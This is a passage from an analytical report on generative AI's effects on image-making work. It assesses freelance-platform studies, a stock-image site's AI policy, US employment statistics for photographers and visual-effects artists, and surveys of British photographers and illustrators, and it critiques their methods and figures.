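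The result also depends on the comparison group. In the same shares, image work lost 14 percent relative to video services but gained 5 percent relative to data entry. Demand for video was growing strongly at the time. According to Freelancer.com figures reported by the trade publication Mi3 in early 2024, videography jobs rose by 54 percent and YouTube editing jobs by 22 percent as brands put more video into their marketing. If brands wanted more video for reasons unrelated to AI, comparing image work with video overstates the loss. Comparing it with data entry may understate the loss, since clients can also hand some data entry to language models.

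Hui and colleagues measured what happens to individual freelancers, whereas Demirci and colleagues collected job postings. Clients hire someone for as few as a quarter of those postings. If the people who stop posting are mostly those who were only asking around, postings can fall a lot while freelancers lose few jobs. But Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had closed an account by then, and those people may have lost the most. Their "after" period also starts in April 2022, three months before the date Demirci and colleagues give for the first public release, so part of it probably shows hardly any effect.

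Freelancers had probably lost a modest amount of image work by mid-2023, but these studies don't establish how much. The loss was probably smaller than for writing, where Demirci and colleagues found 30 percent fewer postings. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent.

By contrast, orders for anime drawings rose steeply on the Chinese platform that Zhang and colleagues studied. Fans may well order more portraits of a favourite character when prices fall, whereas a small company rarely needs more than one logo.

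The data in all three studies of general freelance platforms end by August 2023, so they are limited evidence about the present. Clients in these records were choosing between freelancers and software much weaker than the AI agents of 2026.

### Photo editing, 3D modelling and logos

Demirci and colleagues report that postings fell by 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modelling. The 3D modelling result is less certain. Using one of their four methods, designed for cases where the effect varies between groups or over time, they find a clear fall for graphic design. For 3D modelling, the same method shows a fall of only 3 percent and a slight rise before ChatGPT, neither of them significant.

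This difference makes technical sense because the image generators of 2022 produced flat pictures, while a client who orders a 3D model usually wants a file they can rotate, print or animate. But some clients of 3D artists only want a picture of a product or a room, which a generator could make. The postings don't show how many clients wanted each.

None of the three teams gives separate figures for logos, illustration and photo editing. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) describes people who used to hire a freelancer for a logo and now ask ChatGPT for a simple one. That is plausible for simple logos, but this account doesn't measure the change for logo designers as a group.

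For photography and photo editing, the only figures come from Freelancer.com itself, and they show growth. Mi3 reports 3,625 more photography jobs over the year. Projects involving Lightroom, Adobe's program for sorting and correcting photographs, had the fastest percentage growth of any skill. These are raw numbers with no comparison group, and the company chose which ones to publish. Still, they suggest that clients were paying people to correct existing photographs in 2023. That makes sense, since photographers who sell more shoots have more pictures to correct and may pass some of them to other people. It would be a mistake to apply the 17 percent figure for graphic design and 3D modelling to photographers or retouchers.

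### A stock-image site that let AI pictures in

Stock-image sites provide cleaner evidence, because one of them let AI-generated pictures compete with only some of the pictures it sells. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied this site, one of the largest, in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Its buyers pay a monthly subscription, and contributors receive 33 percent of the net price of each licence. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI-generated pictures if contributors labelled them, but it excluded those showing real brands because of copyright concerns.

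The researchers could therefore compare 1,445 search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI pictures could now appear, with 395 brand names such as Starbucks, where they could not. The labels are fairly reliable because the site has its own tools for detecting AI pictures and suspends contributors who lie. All pictures cost the same, so any income human sellers lose comes from fewer sales, not lower prices.

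In the 2025 version, the number of contributors uploading pictures each month rose by 88 percent, the number uploading pictures made without AI fell by 23 percent, and total sales rose by 39 percent. The Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) revised these figures to the 47 percent rise in contributors mentioned earlier, a 29 percent fall in those working without AI, and an 82 percent rise in total sales. It puts the fall in sales of pictures made without AI at 28 percent. Every result has the same direction in both versions, but the estimated growth in sales has more than doubled, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

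According to the revised figures, the site sold roughly 182 pictures for every 100 it would have sold without the new policy. Of these, 72 were made without AI and 110 with it. About 28 of the 110 AI pictures, or roughly one in four, replaced pictures made without AI, and the other 82 were extra sales. This is the best available measure of how far generated pictures replace photographs and illustrations, but it covers only one site and one kind of buyer.

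Sales of pictures made without AI fell by nearly the same proportion as the number of people offering them, so those who remained sold about as many each as before. People who stopped uploading bore most of the loss. Some of them may have given up, and others may have switched to selling AI pictures. The quality of newly uploaded pictures made without AI also rose by 2 percent, measured by how likely earlier buyers would have been to choose them. Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that weaker contributors left. On Upwork, by contrast, higher earners lost more.

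Contributors working without AI withdrew much more from pictures without people than from pictures of people. Sellers need a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, which is impossible to get for a generated person. The difference also agrees with the perception tests, in which viewers found generated objects harder to recognise as AI-generated than generated people. AI pictures almost completely took over small specialist categories.

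Goldberg and Lam could see whether each picture had sold but not how many times, so their study can't show how much contributors earned. They also left out search terms with more than 10,000 pictures. AI had its largest effects on small categories, so the averages may overstate the change across the whole site. Photographers who lost sales of pictures of tennis balls may also have started photographing Starbucks cafés, which would enlarge the comparison group and exaggerate the losses elsewhere.

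Buyers got more variety and the site sold more, while a large group of contributors lost out. Goldberg told Stanford GSB that the possibility of AI "squeezing humans out" of such markets is a real policy concern, but the two researchers don't think their findings justify banning AI pictures.

### Illustrators and photographers who stop uploading

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators*, studied Pixiv, a large site for drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation. They focused on illustrators who were already active there and did not adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, these illustrators uploaded significantly fewer works. Those who drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI pictures cut back the most. They also began to avoid tags popular with AI pictures and to draw characters from a wider range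 of franchises.

Comic artists reduced their uploads less. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep the style consistent from panel to panel. The same need would protect artists who work on film scenes, at least as long as generators struggle to keep shots consistent.

However, uploads to Pixiv don't measure sales. Many people post there for pleasure or to attract attention, and an illustrator who posts less may have as many paying customers as before. She may also have stopped posting because she does not want a company to train a model on her work.

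Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of that second motive. In 2020 the free photo site Unsplash released 25,000 pictures for training commercial AI systems, and the researchers examined how such a release affects people's willingness to share new work. If photographers hold pictures back because of AI training, human uploads to a site will fall even if no customers have left. Goldberg and Lam's count of contributors has the same weakness, but the fall they found in sales of pictures made without AI is harder to explain this way, since the extra AI pictures sold well.

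### Work that platforms don't record

Jobs on Upwork are typically remote, so its records contain few of the commissions that local photographers live on, such as weddings, school portraits or pictures of houses for sale. The postings that Demirci and colleagues analysed are mostly small, fixed-price jobs, because they left hourly work and the 1 percent of postings with the largest budgets out of the main analysis.

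Visual-effects studios are also missing from these records. They usually give rotoscoping to their own staff or to another company, so the work is not posted on freelance sites. If automatic rotoscoping has reduced the hours that studios pay for, none of these studies could have detected it. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to traditional jobs, where one employee does many connected tasks and the employer has more reason to keep skilled people.

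Work can also move somewhere the researchers can't see. A designer and a regular client may start dealing directly to save the platform's fee, which would look like a lost job in the data even though the designer is as busy as before. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research by Horton, which found that freelancers seldom use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. If that still holds, most of the jobs that disappeared from Upwork did not reappear elsewhere.

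Some of the work may have moved to a different category on the same site. The Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market* describes a study of more than 3 million postings, which did not find the feared wave of job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note in their review that demand for AI-specific tasks has grown on freelance platforms. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of Freelancer.com, cites reports that some freelancers now take only jobs involving generative AI. An illustrator who has switched from drawing book covers to correcting generated ones could drop out of the figures for illustration while still earning money from book covers. Researchers would need to follow the same illustrators across categories and compare their fees to find out whether the new work pays as well as the old.

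## Employment statistics for photographers, visual-effects artists and their industries

Official employment statistics cover many people, such as wedding photographers and the staff of effects studios, who are missing from freelance platforms' records. In the United States, film and media jobs have fallen steeply since 2022, and the number of effects artists on company payrolls fell by a third in two years. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Several analyses find little sign that it caused any, but their measures fit image work badly.

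### Counts, pay and projections

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of jobs in each occupation, the typical pay, and a projection for the next ten years.

| | Photographers | Special-effects artists and animators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 145,000 | 51,900 |
| Share held by self-employed people | 67% | 63% |
| Median yearly pay of employees, May 2025 | $44,660 | $102,030 |
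| Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | −1% | about 0% |

Across all occupations, median pay was $50,980, and the Bureau expects 3 percent more jobs by 2035. The pay figures come from a survey of employers that excludes the self-employed, so they cover only about a third of photographers. The median could stay the same even if freelancers' fees halved.

The Bureau expects AI-generated images to replace some stock photography and phone cameras to reduce the need for professionals. It also expects people to keep wanting portraits and companies to keep hiring photographers for advertisements. It projects that the number of photographers working for employers will shrink, while the number of self-employed photographers will grow because more hobbyists will enter the trade. Total employment could therefore stay nearly flat even if more beginners compete for the same work, which is the outcome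 Ruta and colleagues warned of.

The projection includes about 10,700 openings a year, equal to about 7 percent of all photographers. All of these openings come from people retiring or changing occupation. If newcomers stopped filling them, the number of photographers would fall quickly even without layoffs.

Data USA, a website that republishes official statistics, lists 99,342 photographers in 2014 and 117,868 in 2024. It gives the growth as 18.6 percent a year, but that is the total for the decade, or about 1.7 percent a year. The number of photographers on payrolls may have fallen. An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics survey counted 53,630, and the self-employed share in the table implies about 48,000 in 2025. None of these figures measures how many commissions a photographer gets.

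The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 57,100 effects artists and animators in 2024 and projected 58,000 by 2034, because it expected audiences to want more elaborate games and films. It added that AI might reduce demand by taking over routine tasks. A year later, its count had instead fallen 9 percent, to 51,900.

### Effects artists on company payrolls

The employer survey shows a larger fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reports 26,460 special-effects artists and animators on payrolls in May 2020 and 29,940 in May 2023. *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of official data by Adobe, which sells software to artists, gives a figure of 19,970 for May 2025. That is 33 percent fewer than in 2023 and 25 percent fewer than in 2020.

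Chance is unlikely to explain the drop of nearly 10,000, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the standard error of the 2023 count at 5.8 percent, or about 1,700 people. But each count combines three years of survey replies, and the Bureau warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this limits the counts' use for comparing years. The size and timing of the drop are therefore less certain than its direction.

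The slump in filmmaking explains part of the loss of effects artists' jobs. Employment in film and television production has fallen by more than a third since October 2022, according to Gioino's (2026) Fortune article *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*. In 2023, film and video companies employed 12,280 of the 29,940 effects artists. If those artists had lost their jobs at the same rate as other production workers, about 4,100 jobs would have gone, well under half of the total loss.

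The remaining 6,000 or so either worked elsewhere, for instance at the software publishers that employed 4,360 effects artists in 2023, or lost film jobs faster than their colleagues did. AI is one possible reason for the faster loss of film jobs, and sending effects work to studios abroad is another. Studios may also have replaced staff with freelancers, but the total that includes the self-employed fell too. The Bureau's percentages imply that the count fell by roughly 2,700 self-employed effects artists and 2,500 employed ones between 2024 and 2025.

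Those percentages also imply about 21,700 employees in 2024, so most of the fall had already happened by then. Video generators were still poor, and strikes by writers and actors had stopped much of Hollywood's work in 2023. AI is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the fall up to 2024, though automatic rotoscoping could have contributed.

Adobe reports that median pay for effects artists on payroll rose 17.4 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2025. The gain came before May 2023, since the median then rose only 3 percent by May 2025, from $99,060 to $102,030, which was less than inflation. These figures may also overstate how well artists' pay has held up, because the median can rise without anyone getting a raise when a studio lays off its roto artists and keeps its higher-paid supervisors.

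Employment also fell among graphic designers, whose work overlaps more with what image generators do. According to Adobe, the number on payrolls fell 7.7 percent, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 a year later, while their pay roughly kept up with inflation.

### Why film and media jobs have fallen

American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in about four years, around 50,000 of them in the last year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, a post in an economics newsletter (Politano, 2026). Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Politano found losses this severe and prolonged only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now.

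Richard Florida, the urban researcher who coined the term "creative class", told Gioino he wasn't sure these numbers were right. But Gioino's own count from official data comes close to them, with about 189,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, broadcasting and publishing, even though the publishing figures stop in 2025.

These figures cover all employees in an industry, including a film company's accountants, drivers and carpenters. They leave out the self-employed and effects artists who work for game or software companies.

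Politano doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the losses, and considers it extremely difficult to prove exactly how much AI contributed. Media companies disclose little about their use of AI, partly because they fear a backlash and partly because they need to protect their copyrights. Politano thinks perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Gioino found that performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years.

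This comparison works like a difference-in-differences estimate, so it isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They probably would not have, because theatres and stadiums were probably still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, just as streaming companies began to cut back. Wilkins (2026) reported Politano's count two days later under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, which presents AI as the established cause.

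Axios gives other reasons for the decline. It counts 370,000 jobs lost since 2022 in the information sector, which also includes telecoms and data processing, with about a third of the losses in film and sound recording. That industry faces the end of the streaming boom, studio mergers, and productions leaving the country. Telecoms and traditional publishing have been shrinking for much longer, and many companies hired too many people after the pandemic. Axios accepts that AI has started to affect hiring and firing.

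Mergers are likely to lead to more layoffs regardless of what AI can do. According to the UCSD MacroLab, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, Paramount laid off 2,000 people in 2025 after Skydance took it over. Paramount hopes to save $6 billion over two years by merging with Warner Bros. Discovery, and some analysts expect up to 6,000 more layoffs.

The number of shoot days, or days when a crew films somewhere, helps to separate these explanations. In Los Angeles it fell 46 percent, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, according to Gioino. Software that traces actors or removes wires would cut post-production jobs but not shoot days, while a drop in the number of films and series made would cut both. A fall in filming this large could explain most of the lost film jobs without AI, at least in Los Angeles. That may change as producers replace shoots with generated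 footage, because AI would then reduce shoot days too.

According to Marketing News Canada, employment in the country's media and advertising sector dipped only slightly, to 137,600 jobs in 2024. But traditional media lost more than 11,000 jobs between 2019 and 2024, and newspapers lost over 30 percent of their staff, while digital and agency jobs grew. The figures don't list photographers separately, though newspapers have traditionally employed many of them.

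### California's losses

The most detailed case against AI as the cause of the job losses is *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report that Otis College, an art college in Los Angeles, commissioned from two economic researchers. California's creative economy shrank from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Among the report's nine sectors, film, TV and sound lost 29.6 percent of their jobs and traditional media lost 33.8 percent. The counts come from unemployment-insurance records, which leave out most self-employed people.

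The researchers used shift-share analysis, which splits a change in a state's employment into three parts. Let E be the number of jobs a sector had in California at the start. G is the growth rate of all US employment, Gᵢ the sector's growth rate across the country, and gᵢ its growth rate in California. Then

change in jobs = E × G + E × (Gᵢ − G) + E × (gᵢ − Gᵢ)

These terms are the national, industry and state parts. Suppose a sector has 100,000 jobs in California. Total US employment then grows by 4 percent, while the sector shrinks by 20 percent nationally and 30 percent in California. The national part is +4,000, the industry part is −24,000 and the state part is −10,000, which add up to a loss of 30,000.

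National trends in creative industries account for half of the 114,000 jobs California lost. The other 57,000 are beyond what those trends would predict. Otis College attributes this extra loss to high costs and to restructuring that hit California hardest. California's prices are about 11 percent above the national average, and its housing costs are more than 50 percent above it. Streaming companies had also spent heavily to outdo each other, then cut budgets when subscriptions didn't cover the cost. Much of their production was in California.

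High costs alone can't explain a sudden fall in California's creative jobs. The state was also expensive between 2020 and late 2022, when it gained 68,000 of these jobs and state-specific factors slowed growth only slightly. The end of the streaming boom explains a change around 2022 better than housing prices do.

The calculation divides the loss by location, not cause. If image generators had reduced the demand for illustrators equally in every state, those lost jobs would be in the industry part, so AI may have contributed to that half of the loss. National trends also include California's own losses, which matters when the state has a large share of a trade's jobs. In May 2023, it had 13,470 of the country's 29,940 payroll effects artists, or 45 percent, by the Bureau's count.

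The figures for individual sectors also don't add up to 57,000. The largest state-specific losses that Otis College lists are 4,500 each for creative goods and for independent artists, 4,100 for fashion and 4,000 for new media. Nine sectors losing at most 4,500 each can't lose more than 40,500 together. The error could be in either the total or the list, though the equal split may still be roughly right.

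The researchers then tested whether AI could explain the state part. California's companies might have replaced workers with AI sooner than companies elsewhere because labour there costs more. If so, the sectors most open to automation should have done worst compared with the rest of the country. Instead, the sectors least open to automation did worst.

With only nine sectors, the test could easily miss a real effect, because a correlation across nine points has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The report's claim that all sectors did worse in California than national trends would predict is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the most exposed sectors matched or outperformed the country.

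Survey evidence supports the researchers better on this point. About 21 percent of California's businesses used AI in late 2025, compared with 20 percent nationally, so the state doesn't seem to have automated sooner. In film and sound recording, 43 percent of businesses nationwide used it, so AI could well have had an effect that California shares with other states.

### Occupations most open to automation

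Researchers studying AI's effect across occupations usually start with an exposure index, which scores each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. An occupation with 11 such tasks out of 20 scores 0.55. The researchers then check whether high-scoring occupations have lost more jobs or pay than low-scoring ones.

Otis College used three such indexes. One measures how many of an occupation's tasks language models could largely automate, another measures how many of its activities are highly exposed, and the third measures how well AI's abilities match those the job requires. Employment in the quarter of creative occupations with the highest scores grew faster than employment elsewhere in the economy. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while actors and dancers, whose work is less exposed, lost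 jobs. Employers also continued to advertise two to three times as many highly exposed jobs as less exposed ones, as they had since 2019.

Christos Makridis, an economist at the polling company Gallup, looked only at artists. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he summarises a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that covers 2017 to 2024. The study uses an index for language models on which music directors and composers score about 0.70, special-effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

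Pay in the more exposed artistic occupations rose about as fast as in the others. The estimated difference was slightly positive but not statistically significant. In 2023, employment growth was modestly weaker in some highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

Those results come from the employer survey. Makridis prefers the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes freelancers because it asks people directly. In that survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but this advantage shrank somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose from 2022 onwards. AI is unlikely to have caused the start of that rise, because the first public image generators came out in mid-2022 and ChatGPT at the end of the year. The rise may be part of the recovery from the pandemic.

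Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Post-ChatGPT*, that the findings were "somewhat positive" and that the standard errors were high. The study is precise enough to rule out a collapse in artists' pay, but too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. In the same article, Makridis warned that the study captures the early days of generative AI.

Across the whole economy, too, workers more exposed to AI have not done noticeably worse than less exposed ones. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares fifths of the workforce by exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and 0.85 among the least exposed. Online job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the past year. The economists add that AI could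 be causing pockets of disruption that don't show up in such totals.

### Does growth in exposed jobs rule out AI?

The argument from these findings is that if AI were destroying creative jobs, the jobs most open to automation would shrink, and they haven't, so something else is to blame. This is reasonable evidence against a general collapse of creative work, but much weaker evidence about photographers and effects artists.

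Part of the reason is that Otis College counts software developers as creative workers, and they far outnumber effects artists. Suppose an exposed group consists of a million developers and writers and 30,000 effects artists. If the number of developers and writers grows by 3 percent and the number of effects artists falls by a third, the group gains 30,000 jobs and loses 10,000, so it grows by nearly 2 percent.

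An average across all artistic occupations can also hide a decline in one of them. Most of the fall in the number of visual-effects artists on payrolls had happened by 2024, within the period Makridis studied. But a trade with 20,000 or 30,000 employees has little effect on such an average, or counts as just one occupation among many.

The indexes also don't measure the threat from image software. Makridis's scores and one of the three indexes Otis College used are for language models. An animator's tasks include writing to clients, researching a project and scripting software, which a language model can help with. The score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show how well a video generator could replace the animation itself. A photographer's score on such an index would mostly reflect emails, bookkeeping and captions. One of Otis College's other indexes dates from 2021, before any of the well-known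 image generators reached the public.

Software that speeds up an artist's work and software that lets clients do without the artist both raise the score, so gains in one occupation could cancel losses in another and leave an average near zero.

The Otis analysis also uses two data sources that count different people. Its job-loss figures come from unemployment-insurance records, while its figures for exposed occupations come from the Current Population Survey, which is based on household interviews and includes the self-employed. A compositor who loses a studio job and starts freelancing drops out of the insurance records but still counts as a working artist in the survey. Creative payrolls could therefore shrink while the number of people calling themselves artists grows, even if many of them have less work.

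Averages across all ages may hide losses among beginners. SIEPR describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records to show that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell after 2022, especially in software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. But higher interest rates were already reducing hiring, and once the researchers allowed for this and other influences, the fall among young workers became notable only in 2024. If the same happened in visual effects, roto artists would probably be the first to lose work, but the Bureau's counts don't separate them from senior artists.

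The data are also old, given how fast the software changes. Makridis's end in 2024 and Otis College's in 2025, before AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply. Politano's industry counts are more recent and show job losses speeding up in the latest months, but they can't separate the effects of AI from those of mergers and productions moving abroad.

These weaknesses in the evidence don't prove that AI took the jobs. The drop in shoot days and the early fall in the number of effects artists both suggest that the slump in production was the main cause of job losses up to 2024. To find AI's share, researchers would need to compare workers within the same studios, for example by checking whether paid hours per finished shot fell faster for rotoscoping than for lighting. They would need studios' timesheets for this, because the official occupation codes group rotoscoping, lighting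 and animation together.

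## Surveys of photographers, artists and employers

Official statistics don't show why a client stopped ordering pictures, so trade associations, academics and companies have asked photographers, artists and employers directly. These surveys can be biased because people choose whether to reply and many of the organisations asking have an interest in the answer.

### Three surveys of British photographers

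The Association of Photographers is a British trade body whose members mostly take pictures for advertisers, designers and magazines. It has surveyed them three times about generative AI, software that makes pictures, text or sound on request. According to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, the share of respondents who said they had lost work to it rose from 30 percent in September 2024 to 58 percent in February 2025. It was 58 percent again in January 2026.

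Accounts of the 2025 result conflict. Isabelle Doran, the association's chief executive, wrote in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* that the 30 percent had "increased in five months by 21 per cent", which would make it 36 percent, or 51 percent if she meant percentage points. But the association gives 58 percent in *Illustrators and Image Libraries on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a joint statement with other bodies. Doran also told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the figure was over 58 percent and had doubled in five months (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025), so 58 is almost certainly right. The 21 may come from a different result, since she told the same committee that respondents' average turnover had risen by 21 percent in two years.

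The average reported loss rose from £14,400 in the 2025 survey to £34,900 in 2026, an increase of 142 percent. The association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), mistakenly says that income is "down by 142%". Respondents reported a 10 percent rise in income, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

Photographers can lose work and still earn more. For example, a photographer whose turnover grew from £100,000 to £110,000 may have lost a £35,000 commission that would have raised it to £145,000. But if the photographer filled the free days with another job, the £35,000 overstates the harm. The rise in income reported in a survey also leaves out anyone who gave up photography during the year and so didn't reply.

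### How many members replied

Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports around 600 replies in 2026, or 20 percent of roughly 3,000 members. On those figures, 348 people said they had lost work. The share of the whole membership that had lost work could be from 11.6 percent, if none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost any, to 91.6 percent, if all of them had.

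Neither extreme is likely, but the true share depends on who bothers to reply. Let s be the share of respondents who lost work, and let k be how many times as likely they were to reply as members who lost none. The share of all members who lost work is then

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If photographers who lost work were twice as likely to reply as other members, the 58 percent of respondents who lost work would correspond to 41 percent of all members. If they were half as likely, perhaps because many had let their membership lapse or were too discouraged to answer, it would correspond to 73 percent.

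The survey probably received far fewer than 600 replies. Videomaker lists seven results to one decimal place, from 70.5 to 98.4 percent. Four of them are impossible with exactly 600 replies, but all seven are possible with 129. For example, 91 out of 129 is 70.5 percent and 127 out of 129 is 98.4 percent. A multiple of 129 would also fit, but PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives a total of 628,000 licensed images and an average of 4,800 per person, which works out to about 131 people.

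The 58 percent is 75 of the 129 people who replied. The share among all 3,000 members could be anywhere from 2.5 to 98.2 percent, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered. The 20 percent response rate may refer to a smaller group of about 645 photographers, because the membership also includes assistants, agents, students and businesses.

The association reported a 65 percent fall in licensed images, from about 1.8 million to 628,000, but the average per photographer fell 54 percent, from 10,500 to 4,800. The rest of the drop seems to come from fewer people replying, since the 2025 figures imply about 171 respondents. The number of pictures on the average photographer's website fell from 14,000 to 9,000, which is a drop of 36 percent, not the reported 46.

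A 54 percent fall per photographer is still large, but a few people who license tens of thousands of pictures can greatly affect an average. If several of them replied in 2025 but not in 2026, the average could have halved without any photographer licensing less.

### What the losses add up to

Doran's article puts the 2025 loss for the whole membership at about £43.2 million, which is exactly £14,400 times 3,000. The calculation therefore applies the average loss to every member, including students and agents, and assumes that members who didn't reply lost as much as those who did. If £14,400 is the average only among photographers who lost work, the total would be about £25 million, even if the respondents were typical.

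PhotoWorkout's total of £104.7 million for 2026 is the same calculation with £34,900. PetaPixel prints a loss of "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure shows that this should be £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29, so it seems that only 29 respondents put a figure on their loss, fewer than half of the 75 who said they had lost work. A single loss of £100,000 would be a tenth of the £1.012 million, so a few large claims could explain much of the increase since 2025.

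These figures may also include money that photographers would have passed on to others. Doran told the committee that a typical shoot costs between £29,000 and £100,000. One member reported a drop of £100,000, of which about £20,000 was for the photography. The rest would have paid for equipment, editing, a producer and a stylist. The photographer therefore lost much less than £100,000, but the other people on the shoot lost work too.

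The association's members are also unusual. Doran estimates that England and Wales have about 50,000 professional photographers, and the members surveyed in 2025 had an average turnover of £105,000. A broader survey by Zenfolio (2026), which sells websites and business software to photographers, had less negative results. In 2025, 35 percent of its respondents booked more jobs than the year before, 28 percent booked fewer and 32 percent booked the same number.

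Doran also reported that some established photographers' agents had closed because of generative AI, and that several universities had merged their photography courses into multimedia ones. But she noted that the government's migration advisers had recently included photographers on a temporary shortage list.

### Illustrators and other visual artists

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, which received 549 replies, more than half of respondents had seen their income fall, and 46 percent had lost work because a client chose AI (Corrêa de Brito 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). Doran puts the share of illustrators who had lost work at 32 percent for 2025, with an average loss of £9,262. In an earlier survey by the Society of Authors, whose members differ from the Association's, 26 percent of illustrators had lost work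 (Theatre Full Stop, *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*).

The invitation sent to illustrators, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, probably influenced who replied. Before the questions, it says that some illustrators are already seeing lower fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of their style. It adds that the association wants decision-makers to understand what is happening and will use the answers in reports. An illustrator who has lost a book-cover commission to AI has more reason to reply than one who hasn't.

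This bias matters less for the trend if it is the same every year. A change in who replied could explain the whole rise from 32 to 46 percent only if illustrators who had lost work became 1.8 times as likely to reply, relative to the others, as they were a year earlier. For the photographers' rise from 30 to 58 percent, the factor would have to be 3.2. Photographers who had lost work may have become relatively more likely to reply, because the second survey coincided with a government consultation on AI and copyright, and the association was holding meetings and drafting letters to members of parliament. But a 3.2-fold change in five months would be large, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

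Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, screened participants more carefully. They recruited 35 artists at a professional convention or through artists they trusted. They recruited another 343 online and asked them for proof of professional work, such as a portfolio. Of the 378 respondents, 61 percent said generative AI had disrupted their employment or business.

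Respondents were gloomier about the market than about their own earnings. Ninety percent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 percent said it had reduced their income, and 43 percent were neutral on that question. Some may be turning down fewer offers than before or have replaced the missing work. Others may be judging the market by what they hear from colleagues.

Checking portfolios kept out impostors but did not make the sample representative. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that describing the survey as a study of workplace effects may have attracted people with strong negative views. Of the respondents, 92 percent strongly disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work. The table applies the formula above to all three surveys.

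| If people who lost work were ... as likely to reply | Photographers, 2026 (58% lost work) | Illustrators, 2026 (46% lost work) | Visual artists, 2025–26 (61% disrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| equally | 58% | 46% | 61% |
| twice | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| three times | 32% | 22% | 34% |

Even if affected people were three times as likely to reply, more than a fifth of each group would have lost work or suffered disruption.

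Other surveys measure artists' opinions of AI. AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) describes a survey in which 61 percent of artists called AI a threat to the art workforce and 44 percent called it a positive development. Photographers and designers were more favourable than sculptors and craftspeople. Artists who had used generative AI were less likely to feel threatened by it, but it isn't clear whether using it reassured them or whether worried artists avoided it.

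The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising among full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain, although more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field.

### What artists know about clients who don't call

Some respondents know why they lost a job. According to London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*, Doran told a branch meeting in February 2026 that clients were asking some photographers to pitch against an AI proposal. Artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said clients had sent them AI-generated pictures to work from, so at least those clients were using image generators.

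More often, a client stops calling. Suppose a furniture company that has booked the same photographer every spring doesn't do so this year. It may have used AI to generate its catalogue pictures, but it may also have cut its budget, found a cheaper photographer, reused last year's pictures or hired a new marketing manager who prefers someone else. The photographer loses the same work in every case. AI is the obvious explanation when everybody in the trade is talking about it, but an individual photographer has no comparison group to check it against.

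Photographers can also miss losses that AI did cause. A new online shop that generates all its pictures never contacts a photographer, so nobody reports the missing commission. A client may also be willing to pay less because of AI without mentioning it. The surveys can therefore overstate or understate the losses from AI, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The usual question also doesn't measure how much work has gone, because a person who lost one small job and a person who lost every client both answer yes. Suppose a photographer has n chances of a commission a year, and AI takes each of them with probability q. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 40 chances a year and a q of just over 2 percent, 58 percent of photographers would lose at least one job. The average loss could be larger, because losses are probably concentrated among photographers who work for advertisers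 and shops, but a finding that 58 percent have lost work doesn't mean that anything like 58 percent of the work has gone.

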